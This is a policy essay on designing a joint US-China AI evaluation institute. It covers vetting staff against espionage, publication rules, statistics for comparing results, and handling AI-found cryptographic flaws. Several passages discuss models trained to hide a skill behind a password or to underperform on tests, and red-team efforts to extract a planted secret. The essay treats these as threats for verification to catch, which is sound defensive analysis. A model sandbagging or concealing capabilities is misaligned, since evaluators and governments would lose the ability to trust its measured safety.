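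Information barriers also leak if inspectors can keep changing the threshold. An inspector who could reset the minimum amount of plutonium ten times, halving the possible range each time, would know the true amount to within about a thousandth of the original range. Repeatedly changing the pass mark in the same way would turn a pass-or-fail AI test into a precise score. The two sides should therefore fix the pass mark before the first run and count every repeat.

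### Starting with public weights

Models with public weights avoid most of these difficulties. The developer has already given up the main secret, and evaluators can run the model on their own computers without sending their test questions to anyone else. American and Chinese testers can each download the same model and compare cryptographic hashes to confirm that their files match. Chinese laboratories can test Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma as freely as CAISI tested DeepSeek's models.

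The institute could also use such models to rehearse the harder arrangements. One team would load a public model into an enclave and secretly swap it for another, or train it to hide a skill behind a password, and the other team would try to detect the change. Afterwards both teams could inspect everything to check the findings, which they could never do with a secret model. This would be the nearest AI equivalent of the Joint Verification Experiment, a precedent that Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) also cite.

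Arms control has usually grown in this way. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced weaker ones. The superpowers also accepted inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before their more important long-range ones. The institute would have to include American models from the start, or Beijing could complain that it was examining only Chinese ones. A sensible next step would be to test a secret model that its developer no longer sells, because a leak would harm the company less. Google was similarly cautious in its trial, choosing a small model that was more than a year old when the results came out.

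## How should staff be vetted, and what if some are spies?

Even if a model's weights never leave a secure enclave, the people who test it see the test tasks, the attacks that worked and the model's weak points. Governments usually protect such material through security vetting, which checks whether a person can be trusted with sensitive information. Investigators look into the person's debts, relatives, friends and foreign travel, and above all their loyalty to their own state.

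Passing one government's security check can make a rival government trust someone less. Beijing would see an engineer with an American top-secret clearance as someone US intelligence already trusts. Cleared Americans must also report close and continuing contacts with foreigners, so an American who befriended a Chinese colleague at the institute would have to tell officials in Washington. A Chinese engineer's long career in a military laboratory would reassure Beijing but alarm Washington. Neither government could properly investigate the other's citizens, because it cannot question their neighbours or see their bank records.

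### IIASA had nothing to steal

IIASA did no confidential research, so a spy would have found no secrets there. The director's control over hiring was also partly a precaution against spies. McDonald explains that governments had more say over appointments at other international agencies in Vienna, which presumably made it easier to plant an agent there. The lists of nominees that Moscow sent in the early years must have weakened this protection.

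Staff suspected several colleagues from both East and West of working for intelligence services. Howard Raiffa, the first director, chose to tolerate them, which dismayed American officials. He kept no confidential files and never locked his office. McDonald thinks the suspected Soviet and Eastern European agents were mostly there to watch their own countrymen. Several Easterners asked Raiffa about defecting, and he discouraged them all because a defection would probably have ended the institute.

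Openness did not protect IIASA from a public accusation of spying. In 1981 the British magazine *Now!*, in its final issue, accused Arkady Belozerov, the institute's Soviet secretary for external relations, of involvement in espionage related to North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov denied it, but after talking to Roger Levien, the director, he resigned immediately and went home, saying that even an allegation could damage IIASA. The alleged target was the oil industry rather than the institute's own work. An institute with no secrets can still give a spy a respectable job and a reason to meet people. An AI institute in Zurich would face this risk because Google's engineers work a short tram ride away.

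The resignation did not satisfy Washington. By September 1981 the White House was discussing withdrawal from IIASA in a classified memorandum, although the reply in the National Science Foundation's *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA* gives tight budgets and other priorities as the reasons for ending support. In a March 1982 letter, held in the Reagan Library's *International Institute for Applied System Analysis* folder, Ronald Reagan told the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, that the case raised questions about whether all members' representatives were faithful to the institute's "open and scientific purpose". Reagan also complained that the Soviets and Eastern Europeans had used IIASA to reach Western scientists, techniques and data banks without offering anything comparable in return, which they could have done without employing spies.

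American officials still disagreed about the danger in the spring of 1986. An intelligence assessment warned that the Soviets could exploit IIASA to get advanced American technical information and perhaps to use supercomputers. It concluded that the way the institute worked made it impossible to deny them that access. But on 4 April the US embassy in Vienna reported, in a cable in the Reagan Library's *(International Institute for Applied System Analysis) IIASA* folder, that the potential for illicit transfers had shrunk. In the 1970s IIASA had bought a state-of-the-art VAX computer, the first in Austria to run Unix, but by 1986 Eastern Europeans could use similar machines elsewhere. The institute paid for its connections to American data banks by the minute and received itemised bills, so managers would notice anyone who browsed at length. They had also refused to help East Germany buy IBM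 personal computers. However, the embassy got most of this information from IIASA's managers, who wanted the US to resume funding the institute.

IIASA rearranged its international computer connections during the 1980s, and in 1989 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences arranged for two computer security experts from AT&T Bell Laboratories to visit. McDonald could not establish which of the institute's measures helped ease Washington's concerns. Among people who know about the classified record of Soviet misuse, some think it fully justified the American withdrawal of support, while others call it an embarrassment to US intelligence.

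IIASA faced another accusation in 2025, when the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* alleged that a Russian fund under EU sanctions had paid one of its researchers for work outside the institute. The researcher denied involvement with the fund, and IIASA said its own inquiry had found no evidence of wrongdoing. TRT World's *Austria faces fresh Russian espionage claims after government promises law change* (2025) explains that Austrian prosecutors have difficulty pursuing suspected spying that does not harm Austria. The government has promised to widen the offence. Until it does, Austria is a less attractive host, because spies at an AI institute would mostly harm the United States or China.

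### A laboratory full of secrets

Britain took the opposite approach with the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury in November 2010. British telecoms companies were using equipment from Huawei, a Chinese firm, and the government worried about the risk to national security. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its annual budget, but everyone who worked there needed the same clearance as members of the British intelligence services.

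At the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), security clearance typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it. One recruit failed to get clearance in 2018 and had to leave, and the requirement ruled out many others before they started, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Huawei had to let people trusted by British intelligence read its source code. When the centre moved to a new building in 2018, British officials checked that the building was secure, and Huawei's headquarters separately approved it to hold all of the company's code.

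From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre's work. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The British agency had the final say over which products to examine. Every year, cleared auditors from Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre through its money, hiring or supplies. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that the audit for 2020 found two problems. Six of nine hardware orders had arrived late, and the managing director's letter of authority from Huawei had expired in December without a replacement. Neither problem did serious harm, but a developer that wanted to obstruct an AI evaluation could also deliver equipment late or let a manager's authority lapse.

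The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident over time. In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), it still accepted that Britain had sufficiently reduced any risks from Huawei's equipment. Two years later it gave only "limited assurance". According to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the board had found "serious and systematic defects" in the company's software engineering but did not blame the Chinese state for them. The board's next report discussed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, Converge Digest noted. During 2020 the company fixed every vulnerability the centre had reported, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

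The centre was clearly good at finding bad code. It was probably less able to rule out sabotage, because in badly written software a deliberate weakness can look just like a mistake. AI testers would have similar trouble telling a model that cannot do a task from one whose developer has trained it to fail.

American sanctions then disrupted the arrangement. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei's British company, including the centre, on a trade blacklist. Huawei moved the centre into a new company in November 2020, which the board described as the only way to keep it going. By then the British government had decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks by 2027, after its cyber agency concluded that new American rules would make it too hard to vouch for some future products. The government has since replaced the oversight board with what it calls "stronger departmental governance arrangements",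 although Huawei equipment remains in British networks, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

The Huawei centre shows that a company will let a foreign state's cleared staff study its secrets if it has enough to gain. Huawei wanted to keep selling in Britain, but the leading American AI companies have little business in China, so Beijing could not offer them a similar reward. And because one state had cleared all the staff, the centre's findings were designed to convince only that state, whereas a joint institute has to convince two.

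### Attacks from outside

Vetting staff does not stop outsiders from spying. In April 2018 four Russian military intelligence officers parked a hired car beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment in the boot for breaking into its wireless network. Dutch military intelligence caught them, and the Dutch government expelled them and published the details that October. At the time of the attempt, the organisation was working on two cases that could embarrass Moscow: the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England and an alleged chemical attack in Syria. The officers had also bought train tickets to Switzerland, where one of the laboratories that analyse the organisation's samples is. Russia said the trip was routine.

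Russia was a member of the organisation and had its own delegation there, so membership of a joint institute would not guarantee good behaviour either. An AI institute would be at least as attractive a target, since it would hold records of how to get round leading models' safeguards. The machines that hold those records should have no wireless equipment or internet connection.

In a more encouraging case, also in The Hague, the Dutch civilian intelligence service announced in 2022 that it had stopped a Russian officer from taking up an internship at the International Criminal Court. The officer had spent years building a false Brazilian identity, and the court had accepted the application. A small international body can rarely uncover that kind of deception without help, so the institute needs a host country with a capable counter-intelligence service.

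### Who should check whom

The hardest person to vet may be an honest one whose government asks them to spy after they are hired. Suppose a Chinese engineer joins the institute to do cyber tests. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they know of it secret. Chinese officials say that foreign critics misread the law, which also requires the intelligence services to respect people's rights. But an intelligence officer could still call the engineer two years into the job, and the engineer could have no safe way to refuse or to tell the director. American law puts less pressure on individuals, though it can force communications companies to help with surveillance and forbid them to mention it. An American engineer might also agree to help US intelligence without legal pressure.

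| Who does the vetting | What it could catch | What happens to the Chinese engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Each state, for its own citizens | People whom their own government distrusts | Passes, because Beijing sees nothing wrong with the duty to help |
| The host state | False identities, criminal records, known agents | Passes, unless the host has evidence of intelligence work |
| The institute | False qualifications, debts, conflicts of interest | Passes after promising independence, but the law still applies |
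| All of them, with a right to object | Anything that one of them knows and will act on | Washington can object because of the law alone |

The last option is best, provided the charter limits objections. China's law applies to every Chinese citizen, so Washington could cite it to keep all of them out if its right to object were unlimited. Objections should therefore count towards the same cap as refusals of testers, perhaps one in ten within each speciality. The institute and the host would check everyone first, and then both powers would see the names. Applicants should not need a national clearance to apply, but they should have to declare any they hold and any duty to report on colleagues.

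Even combined vetting would miss many spies. A government will approve its own agent, so only the host and the rival are likely to object. If each independently caught one spy in five, together they would catch 36% of them. If each wrongly rejected one honest applicant in ten, the institute would lose 19% of such applicants. Like Raiffa, the institute would have to assume that some of its staff report to an intelligence service, and it would have to limit what they could take.

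### Limiting what a spy can take

Need-to-know rules divide the work so that few people see all of it. In a cyber evaluation, one American and one Chinese engineer could test whether the model finds flaws in software, while a second pair tests whether it can turn a known flaw into a working attack. If Beijing pressured one of the Chinese engineers, that engineer could reveal only about half of the test. But the two leads would still have to see everything, and engineers who know only half of the test are less likely to notice cheating in the other half.

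Paired access would probably help the engineer most. Nobody would open the logs or use a test computer without a colleague from the other side in the room, and the computer would record every command. The engineer could then truthfully tell an intelligence officer that copying a file was impossible with an American watching. Logging alone is weaker. US prosecutors said a Google engineer took files about the company's AI chips by pasting them into a notes program, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those to a personal account. This went on for about a year before Google noticed.

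Testers would still remember the attacks, but a six-month cooling-off period before they leave would give developers time to repair the weaknesses the testers know about. The engineer's legal duty to report would remain, but they would have less worth reporting. The period is less useful for general skills, such as knowing how to get the best performance out of a model, because these stay valuable longer.

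The institute also needs a rule for accusations, because a false one could be used to remove a good tester. Belozerov's case shows how quickly an unproven story can end a career. An accused person should lose access the same day but keep their salary while a panel from third countries reviews the evidence. The accused person's government should choose a temporary replacement from candidates everyone has already vetted, so that its side is not left short of a tester. If the accuser will not show the panel any evidence, the accusation should count as one of the accuser's refusals. Intelligence services hate revealing their sources, so an accuser would sometimes use up a refusal even when the accusation was true.

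### Do the tests teach dangerous skills?

Some of what staff learn would be dangerous even if none of them were spies. A tester measuring how much a model helps an attacker has to get it to produce the best attack it can, then check that the attack works. American officials could reasonably ask why they should pay for Chinese engineers to practise this on American models, and Chinese officials could ask the same about American engineers.

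The best reply is that the institute can limit itself to methods both sides already have. Both governments employ skilled hackers, who would learn little from watching a model exploit a flaw already in public databases. The results would still be useful because both governments fear criminals and terrorists. To guard against them, the governments need to know whether a model enables amateurs to use known methods, rather than whether it can surprise an intelligence agency.

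Agreeing on what both sides already have would be harder, because neither will reveal its secret methods. They would have to work from published material, which developers may have used to train their models. Testers could partly solve this by writing new programs that contain familiar kinds of flaw, so that the model cannot answer from memory.

A capable model might also go beyond the agreed methods and find an unknown flaw in software that people use. Both governments would want it. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and American agencies can keep some flaws secret for their own use. The test network should therefore run mostly on software written for the institute. A new flaw in a program that nobody else uses is worth little, though the technique that found it could still be valuable.

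The rule works less well for weapons of mass destruction, because the institute would also have staff from third countries. The United States and China both know how to build nuclear weapons, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them from teaching a Swiss referee how to do it. A leak about biological weapons to a terrorist group could be catastrophic for both powers, even if neither had learned anything new from the other. Tests in these fields should stay in national laboratories, or run automatically in an enclave that releases only a score. The institute's staff could still test a model's safeguards by giving it a harmless made-up secret, telling it not to reveal the secret, and seeing how easily they can get it out.

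## What should the institute publish, and who decides?

An institute that published nothing would keep dangerous methods safe, but outsiders could not judge its work, and each government could describe the findings however it liked. It would produce four kinds of output, and each needs its own rule:

- methods, such as the design of a test and the way testers score it;
- raw results, such as the number of runs in which a model did something dangerous;
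- judgements of risk, such as a conclusion that a model is too dangerous to release;
- warnings of urgent danger.

Governments could require their approval for a paper about test design without doing much harm, but requiring it for a warning might delay the warning until it is too late.

### How much say governments should have

IIASA's Eastern bloc members and Japan at first wanted member organisations to approve its publications in advance, but McDonald recounts that they settled for a disclaimer. McDonald's own history of the institute has one on its cover, saying that the views inside "do not necessarily represent those of the Institute" or its members. A government that disliked a paper could therefore treat it as one scientist's opinion.

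The same arrangement would suit an AI institute's research on methods, with a short check for secrets before publication. It would not suit test results, because neither government would have much reason to act on a finding that the institute itself did not endorse.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments far more control. Scientists write its long reports, but representatives of 195 states approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Governments that have argued over every sentence find it harder to disown the result. But critics have accused the panel of softening its predictions to reach a compromise. The whole process also takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), while AI companies replace their models within months. The UN's biodiversity panel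 usually checks its summaries less closely, but lets governments help set the scope of each assessment at the start. An AI institute could take this further by letting governments argue about the test plan but giving them no say over the findings.

Expert reports on AI already limit governments' control over the text. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts of the interim International AI Safety Report, published in May 2024, and record dissent, but the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had the final say. Ireland's representative recorded an objection that the tone was "excessively negative". The United States declined to back the second full edition, published in February 2026, but could not block its publication.

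The UN's scientific panel on AI also limits governments' influence. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. They serve as individual experts, and their yearly summary is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

Neither body tests models. The interim safety report used only published sources, and Pouget and colleagues note that it had no way to include classified or company data. A joint institute would work mostly with secret material, so readers could not check its conclusions against other research and would depend much more on knowing which testers disagreed and why.

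### Leaving the verdict to governments

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna gives no verdict on whether a suspicious event was a nuclear explosion. Its data centre collects signals from more than 300 monitoring facilities and sends them to every member state, both raw and analysed. The members make the final judgement, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*.

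On 6 February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, replied the same day that its stations had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test. The stations can detect such explosions if they are equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, as Floyd noted in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). Within a week a Chinese ambassador cited Floyd's reply to rebut the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

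Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that on 17 February another American official gave the time of the alleged test and an approximate magnitude of 2.75. That day Floyd (2026) disclosed that the stations had picked up two very small seismic events at the stated time, 12 seconds apart. They were too weak for anyone to identify the cause from this data with confidence. VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre, explains that the organisation cannot take the matter further without on-site inspections and formal consultations. It will not have those powers until the treaty comes into force.

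JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) quotes both of Floyd's statements. The statements are consistent, but Beijing could point to the first and Washington to the second. Floyd had given the detection limit from the start, but a politician can easily leave a limit out when quoting.

An AI institute should state each finding and its limits in the same sentence. If a model does nothing dangerous in 200 runs, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous behavior is below about 1.5%. They cannot exclude a rate of 0.5%, because a model with that rate would get through 200 runs without an incident 37% of the time. The institute should also report small oddities in its first release. If they come out later, people will suspect it was hiding them.

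The institute can safely say a little more than the CTBTO does. If the two governments have agreed on a threshold, the institute can report whether a result crossed it. Each government should decide in its own name whether the model is too dangerous to sell, because that is a political judgement.

### The Salisbury samples

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends samples to national laboratories. In March 2026 it had 29 in 24 countries, including two each in the United States, China and Russia and one in Iran (OPCW, *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples*, 2026). A laboratory must normally take a proficiency test every year, and its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. Four laboratories were suspended and, judging by the grades, they were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. The Chinese and Russian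 laboratories had only As.

An AI institute could grade its testers in much the same way, by checking how accurately each team measures a skill hidden in a public model. A team that failed would not test real models until it passed.

The OPCW's system came under political attack after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW for help. On 4 April, before the OPCW's results were ready, Russia proposed a joint British-Russian inquiry. Six of the executive council's 41 members voted for it, 15 voted against and 17 abstained, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia's proposals at OPCW*.

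Four laboratories then analysed the samples and confirmed the identity of the poison. The OPCW sent its report to Britain and, at Britain's request, to all other members. The report identified the chemical but not who had made it.

On 14 April the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Moscow had received confidential findings from the Swiss laboratory at Spiez. The findings supposedly showed BZ, a different agent that Lavrov said NATO countries had stocked, and one of the chemicals used to make it (PBS, *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*). Lavrov asked why the OPCW had left them out of its report (TASS, *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts' conclusions on Salisbury case omitted*).

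The OPCW's own laboratory had put the BZ ingredient in a control sample as part of its normal quality checks, and two of the outside laboratories had correctly found it. The organisation's head, Ahmet Üzümcü, told the council that the ingredient had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2018).

The Swiss laboratory could not clear this up itself because its contract with the OPCW required confidentiality. The OPCW had also refused a Russian request to name the laboratories involved, according to a Spiez official's reply quoted in Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). The OPCW still keeps their names secret, according to its *Designated Laboratories*.

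Russia had a better argument about the data. Its ambassador said that experts needed the chemical and spectral analysis to reach a final conclusion, and that the OPCW had given it only to London (Shulgin, 2018, in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*). Üzümcü said the OPCW did not share the laboratories' full reports with member states because doing so could reveal which laboratories had written them. Either way, Russian scientists could not check the laboratories' work.

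Seeing the data would probably not have changed Moscow's position, since Shulgin also demanded access to the victims and to everything Britain knew. But Russia would have had one fewer objection to raise with countries that had not taken sides. An AI institute should write its reports mainly for such countries, because a government whose model has done badly may reject any result.

Hiding the testers' identity would achieve little at a joint institute, where everyone would know that an American and a Chinese team had run the test. The institute should name the teams but not their members, who could be punished at home for an unwelcome result. Each team should be free to correct anyone who misquotes its results. Control samples are also worth copying. The institute could mix a model with known behaviour into each batch and leave a sealed description of it with a referee from a third country,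 so that nobody could later present the control's results as a scandal.

### When two teams disagree

Suppose an American and a Chinese team each run the same model 200 times. The Americans see dangerous behaviour in 8% of their runs and the Chinese in 14% of theirs, or 16 runs against 28. The standard error of the difference shows how much the gap would typically vary by luck if the teams repeated the test:

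√(0.08 × 0.92 / 200 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 200) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

The gap of six points is therefore 1.9 standard errors. If both teams were measuring the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap that large slightly more than 5% of the time, so it is hard to exclude. If they had got these percentages from 800 runs each, the gap would be 3.9 standard errors, and chance would produce it only about once in 8,000 tries.

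But the extra runs do not settle the argument. Suppose the governments have agreed that a rate above 10% calls for extra safeguards. With 200 runs, the Americans can say with 95% confidence that the rate is between 4% and 12%, and the Chinese that it is between 9% and 19%. Both ranges include 10%, so neither team knows whether the model passes. With 800 runs, the ranges narrow to 6.1–9.9% and 11.6–16.4%. The Americans now confidently pass the model and the Chinese confidently fail it, so the teams are almost certainly measuring different things.

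The two teams can find out why their figures differ by swapping set-ups. If the Americans also get about 14% with the Chinese instructions and tools, the set-up explains the gap. Differences in settings and software similarly explained most of the gap in the allied network's maths scores. If each team still gets its original figure with either set-up, the referee should look at the people, the computers and the copies of the model.

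The teams should fix the number of runs before they start. Otherwise a team could keep adding runs until its result fell below the threshold by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 8% and 14%, each team needs about 420 runs. With 200 runs each, they would miss it about half the time. These figures assume that the runs are independent. Twenty attempts at each of ten tasks usually provide less information than one attempt at each of 200 tasks, so the plan should also fix the number of tasks.

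The governments should therefore agree on the test, the sample size, the threshold and a publication date before anyone sees a result. On that date the institute publishes both teams' figures, and neither government can stop it. It should not publish only the average, 11%, because that would hide the disagreement. It also cannot count every success by either team, as it could in a hacking test, because one success proves that a model can do something but not how often it does it.

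If the two states' teams disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold, the model should fail at first. Otherwise, the developer's home team could clear any model by reporting a low figure. Because this rule would let a hostile team fail any model by reporting a high figure, testers from third countries should rerun the test within, say, 60 days, and their result should decide the outcome.

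| Output | When both powers see it | When the public sees it | Who can delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Before the test | Within 30 days after the test, without secret tasks | Either lead, but only to remove secrets |
| Raw results | At the same time, two weeks before publication | On the agreed date, with margins of error and any dissent | Nobody; the developer can point out errors and secrets and attach a reply |
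| Judgements of risk | When a government makes one | When that government chooses | Each government, for its own judgement |
| Urgent warnings | At the same time, within a day | Within a week, or at once if an attack has begun | Nobody |

A government that cannot stop the institute from publishing test results may refuse the test instead. The charter could discourage this by letting the institute publish a list of the tests each side has refused. Some governments would accept the bad publicity, but they would find it harder to claim that the institute had cleared their models.

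### A discovery that threatens both sides

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

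Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's chief technology officer called the discovery new and valid on 3 December. Neither the companies' statement nor the British comments mention any warning to China.

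The public heard about it in a confusing order. On Monday of that week, Anthropic described a different, theoretical attack on post-quantum standards. On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency urged faster upgrades because of private disclosures from AI companies, but it also joined a statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin hit a two-year low on Thursday. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was.

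If a joint institute had found these weaknesses while testing an American model, it could not have treated them as an ordinary result. Publishing the method on a fixed date could have helped criminals attack systems that nobody had yet upgraded. If the institute had told only Washington, it would probably have collapsed as soon as Beijing found out.

The institute would have to send both governments the same short notice saying which systems are at risk, how sure the testers are and what to do about it. It could use the incident channel that the two governments promised in September, once they decide who answers it. One day is a reasonable deadline for sending the notice, given that China requires companies to report flaws in their products within two days. Either lead or the director should be able to send it without a vote.

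The institute would not owe either government the method. The logs should stay encrypted until both agree that their important systems are safe.

American officials would object that naming a weak algorithm shows a rival where to look. A Chinese laboratory with a strong model might then find the attack on its own and use it before American organisations upgraded. The companies seem to have had a similar worry, since they withheld even the dates.

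But two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third probably could too. Chinese models are already good at related work. Researchers in Finland and China credited them with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposed Chinese security standards, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). The Shanghai AI Laboratory found weaknesses in three of the proposals and told their designers. Nobody yet relies on these proposals, so the cases do not prove that Chinese models could break widely used cryptography, but they suggest that withholding such findings from Beijing might give Washington only a short lead. Replacing cryptography takes much longer. Britain's timetable sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems.

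Intelligence agencies might still want that lead, because an unrepaired weakness could let them read the other side's messages. This is probably the strongest reason for either government to reject a rule of equal warning.

Beijing would also want proof, because it could suspect that an unexplained warning was a trick to push China towards American standards, especially as it is choosing its own. Some attacks are easy to prove. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two that affected no systems in use. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovered the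 keys. The AES result was harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but experts still have to make sure that it proves the right statement.

The institute could demonstrate an attack like the one on HAWK without handing over any code. Chinese officials would create a new pair of keys and give the institute the public key, and the institute would work out the secret key. For a subtler weakness, cryptographers from third countries would have to study the attack and vouch for it.

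Public warnings need more care because a false alarm can move markets. The two governments should have up to a week to agree on the wording. If they cannot, the director should publish only which systems are at risk and how to protect them.

All this would apply only to the institute's own discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries while testing their own models before release, when a company would have no duty to a joint institute. The governments could extend the duty to companies, but the US government would be reluctant. On the day of the companies' announcement, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in a statement that their cooperation with the federal government was essential to American commercial leadership and national security. Developers could also search their models for such weaknesses before submitting them, so that their own government heard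 about any discoveries first. The Chinese government would then learn of an American company's discovery only if the US government chose to share it.

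## Would separate national testing work better?

Instead of founding a joint institute, the United States and China could each test their own country's models and tell each other how they do it. CAISI already tests American models when their developers agree, and China requires companies to register their models and have them tested. Chen reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) that in July 2026 Chinese authorities were also building a national safety benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers.

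### Safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now and expects the most important decisions to be made inside each country. Talks would still help each country build safer systems and see what precautions the other takes.

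Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously and test for it, the Americans cannot assume this is true. But a long technical conversation often reveals whether people have thought hard about a problem. Someone who has run a test can explain why its first version failed and which results looked suspicious.

Answering technical questions well is good evidence that a government tested a model competently, but it is poor evidence that the government is reporting the results honestly. A government that had tested a model thoroughly, found something alarming and decided to hide it could answer just as well.

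The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September fit this approach. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They include no means of enforcement or verification.

Sheehan also says the talks should not become a place for China to offer more safety in return for looser chip controls, and that the Americans should walk away if that is all Beijing wants. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise recommends keeping export controls out of the technical exchange. A joint institute could hardly keep them out, because it would need licensed chips before it could open.

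Sheehan admits that parallel safety "might well prove insufficient", in which case the two countries would have to adapt quickly. But they could not build an institute quickly, so if they wait for clear proof that they need one, it may not be ready in time.

### What a joint institute would add

The main benefit of a joint institute would be results that both governments accept, because each government's own people would have watched the tests. Separate testing can produce such results only for models with public weights. If Beijing announced that a new closed model had passed its safety tests, Washington would have to rely on the announcement and whatever its diplomats and spies could learn. Chinese testers are not much better placed to check closed American models, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China.

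Supporters of separate testing can reply that two independent tests are better than one shared test. Suppose each country's method misses a hidden dangerous skill 40% of the time. If the methods fail independently, both will miss it only 16% of the time, whereas a single method agreed by compromise might still miss it 40%. This is a good reason for an institute to let its American and Chinese teams use their own methods as well as a common one. It is a weaker reason to keep the teams apart, because a second team helps only if it has access to the model.

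Joint testing would also build working relationships before anything goes wrong. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from experts in an unofficial dialogue between the two countries that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, leaders might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before that happens. Engineers who had spent a year reading each other's logs could probably tell a runaway agent from an attack sooner than officials who had never met.

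But contacts between the two countries have often failed when they were most needed. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalled some examples in ChinaTalk shortly before the September summit. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

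Beijing could recall its staff from an institute in the same way. But a permanent institute has one advantage over a series of meetings, because its staff keep working if a government does nothing, whereas the next meeting would not take place.

The institute could also develop verification tools. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines how joint research could leak secrets, advance dangerous capabilities or create opportunities for harm, and finds that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable subjects. The Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together seismologists from East and West, is a precedent. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that the group spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the 1996 nuclear test ban. The scientists had much of the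 technical work ready before their governments agreed on the treaty.

The group did this without an institute of its own. Daley suggests that an AI version could begin with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones, so tools alone do not justify a new organisation. The case for one would be stronger once the two sides had equipment that both needed to guard.

### Fears in Washington and Beijing

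Many American officials would worry most about improving China's models. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains that a developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. The model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training reinforces whatever worked. Automatic scoring makes a test easy for a rival to repeat, but it also makes the test useful for this kind of training.

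RAND's second example is research into the internal workings of models. Researchers do this work mainly to show that a system is safe, but in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs. These designs help developers with fewer resources, including Chinese companies that cannot freely buy American chips.

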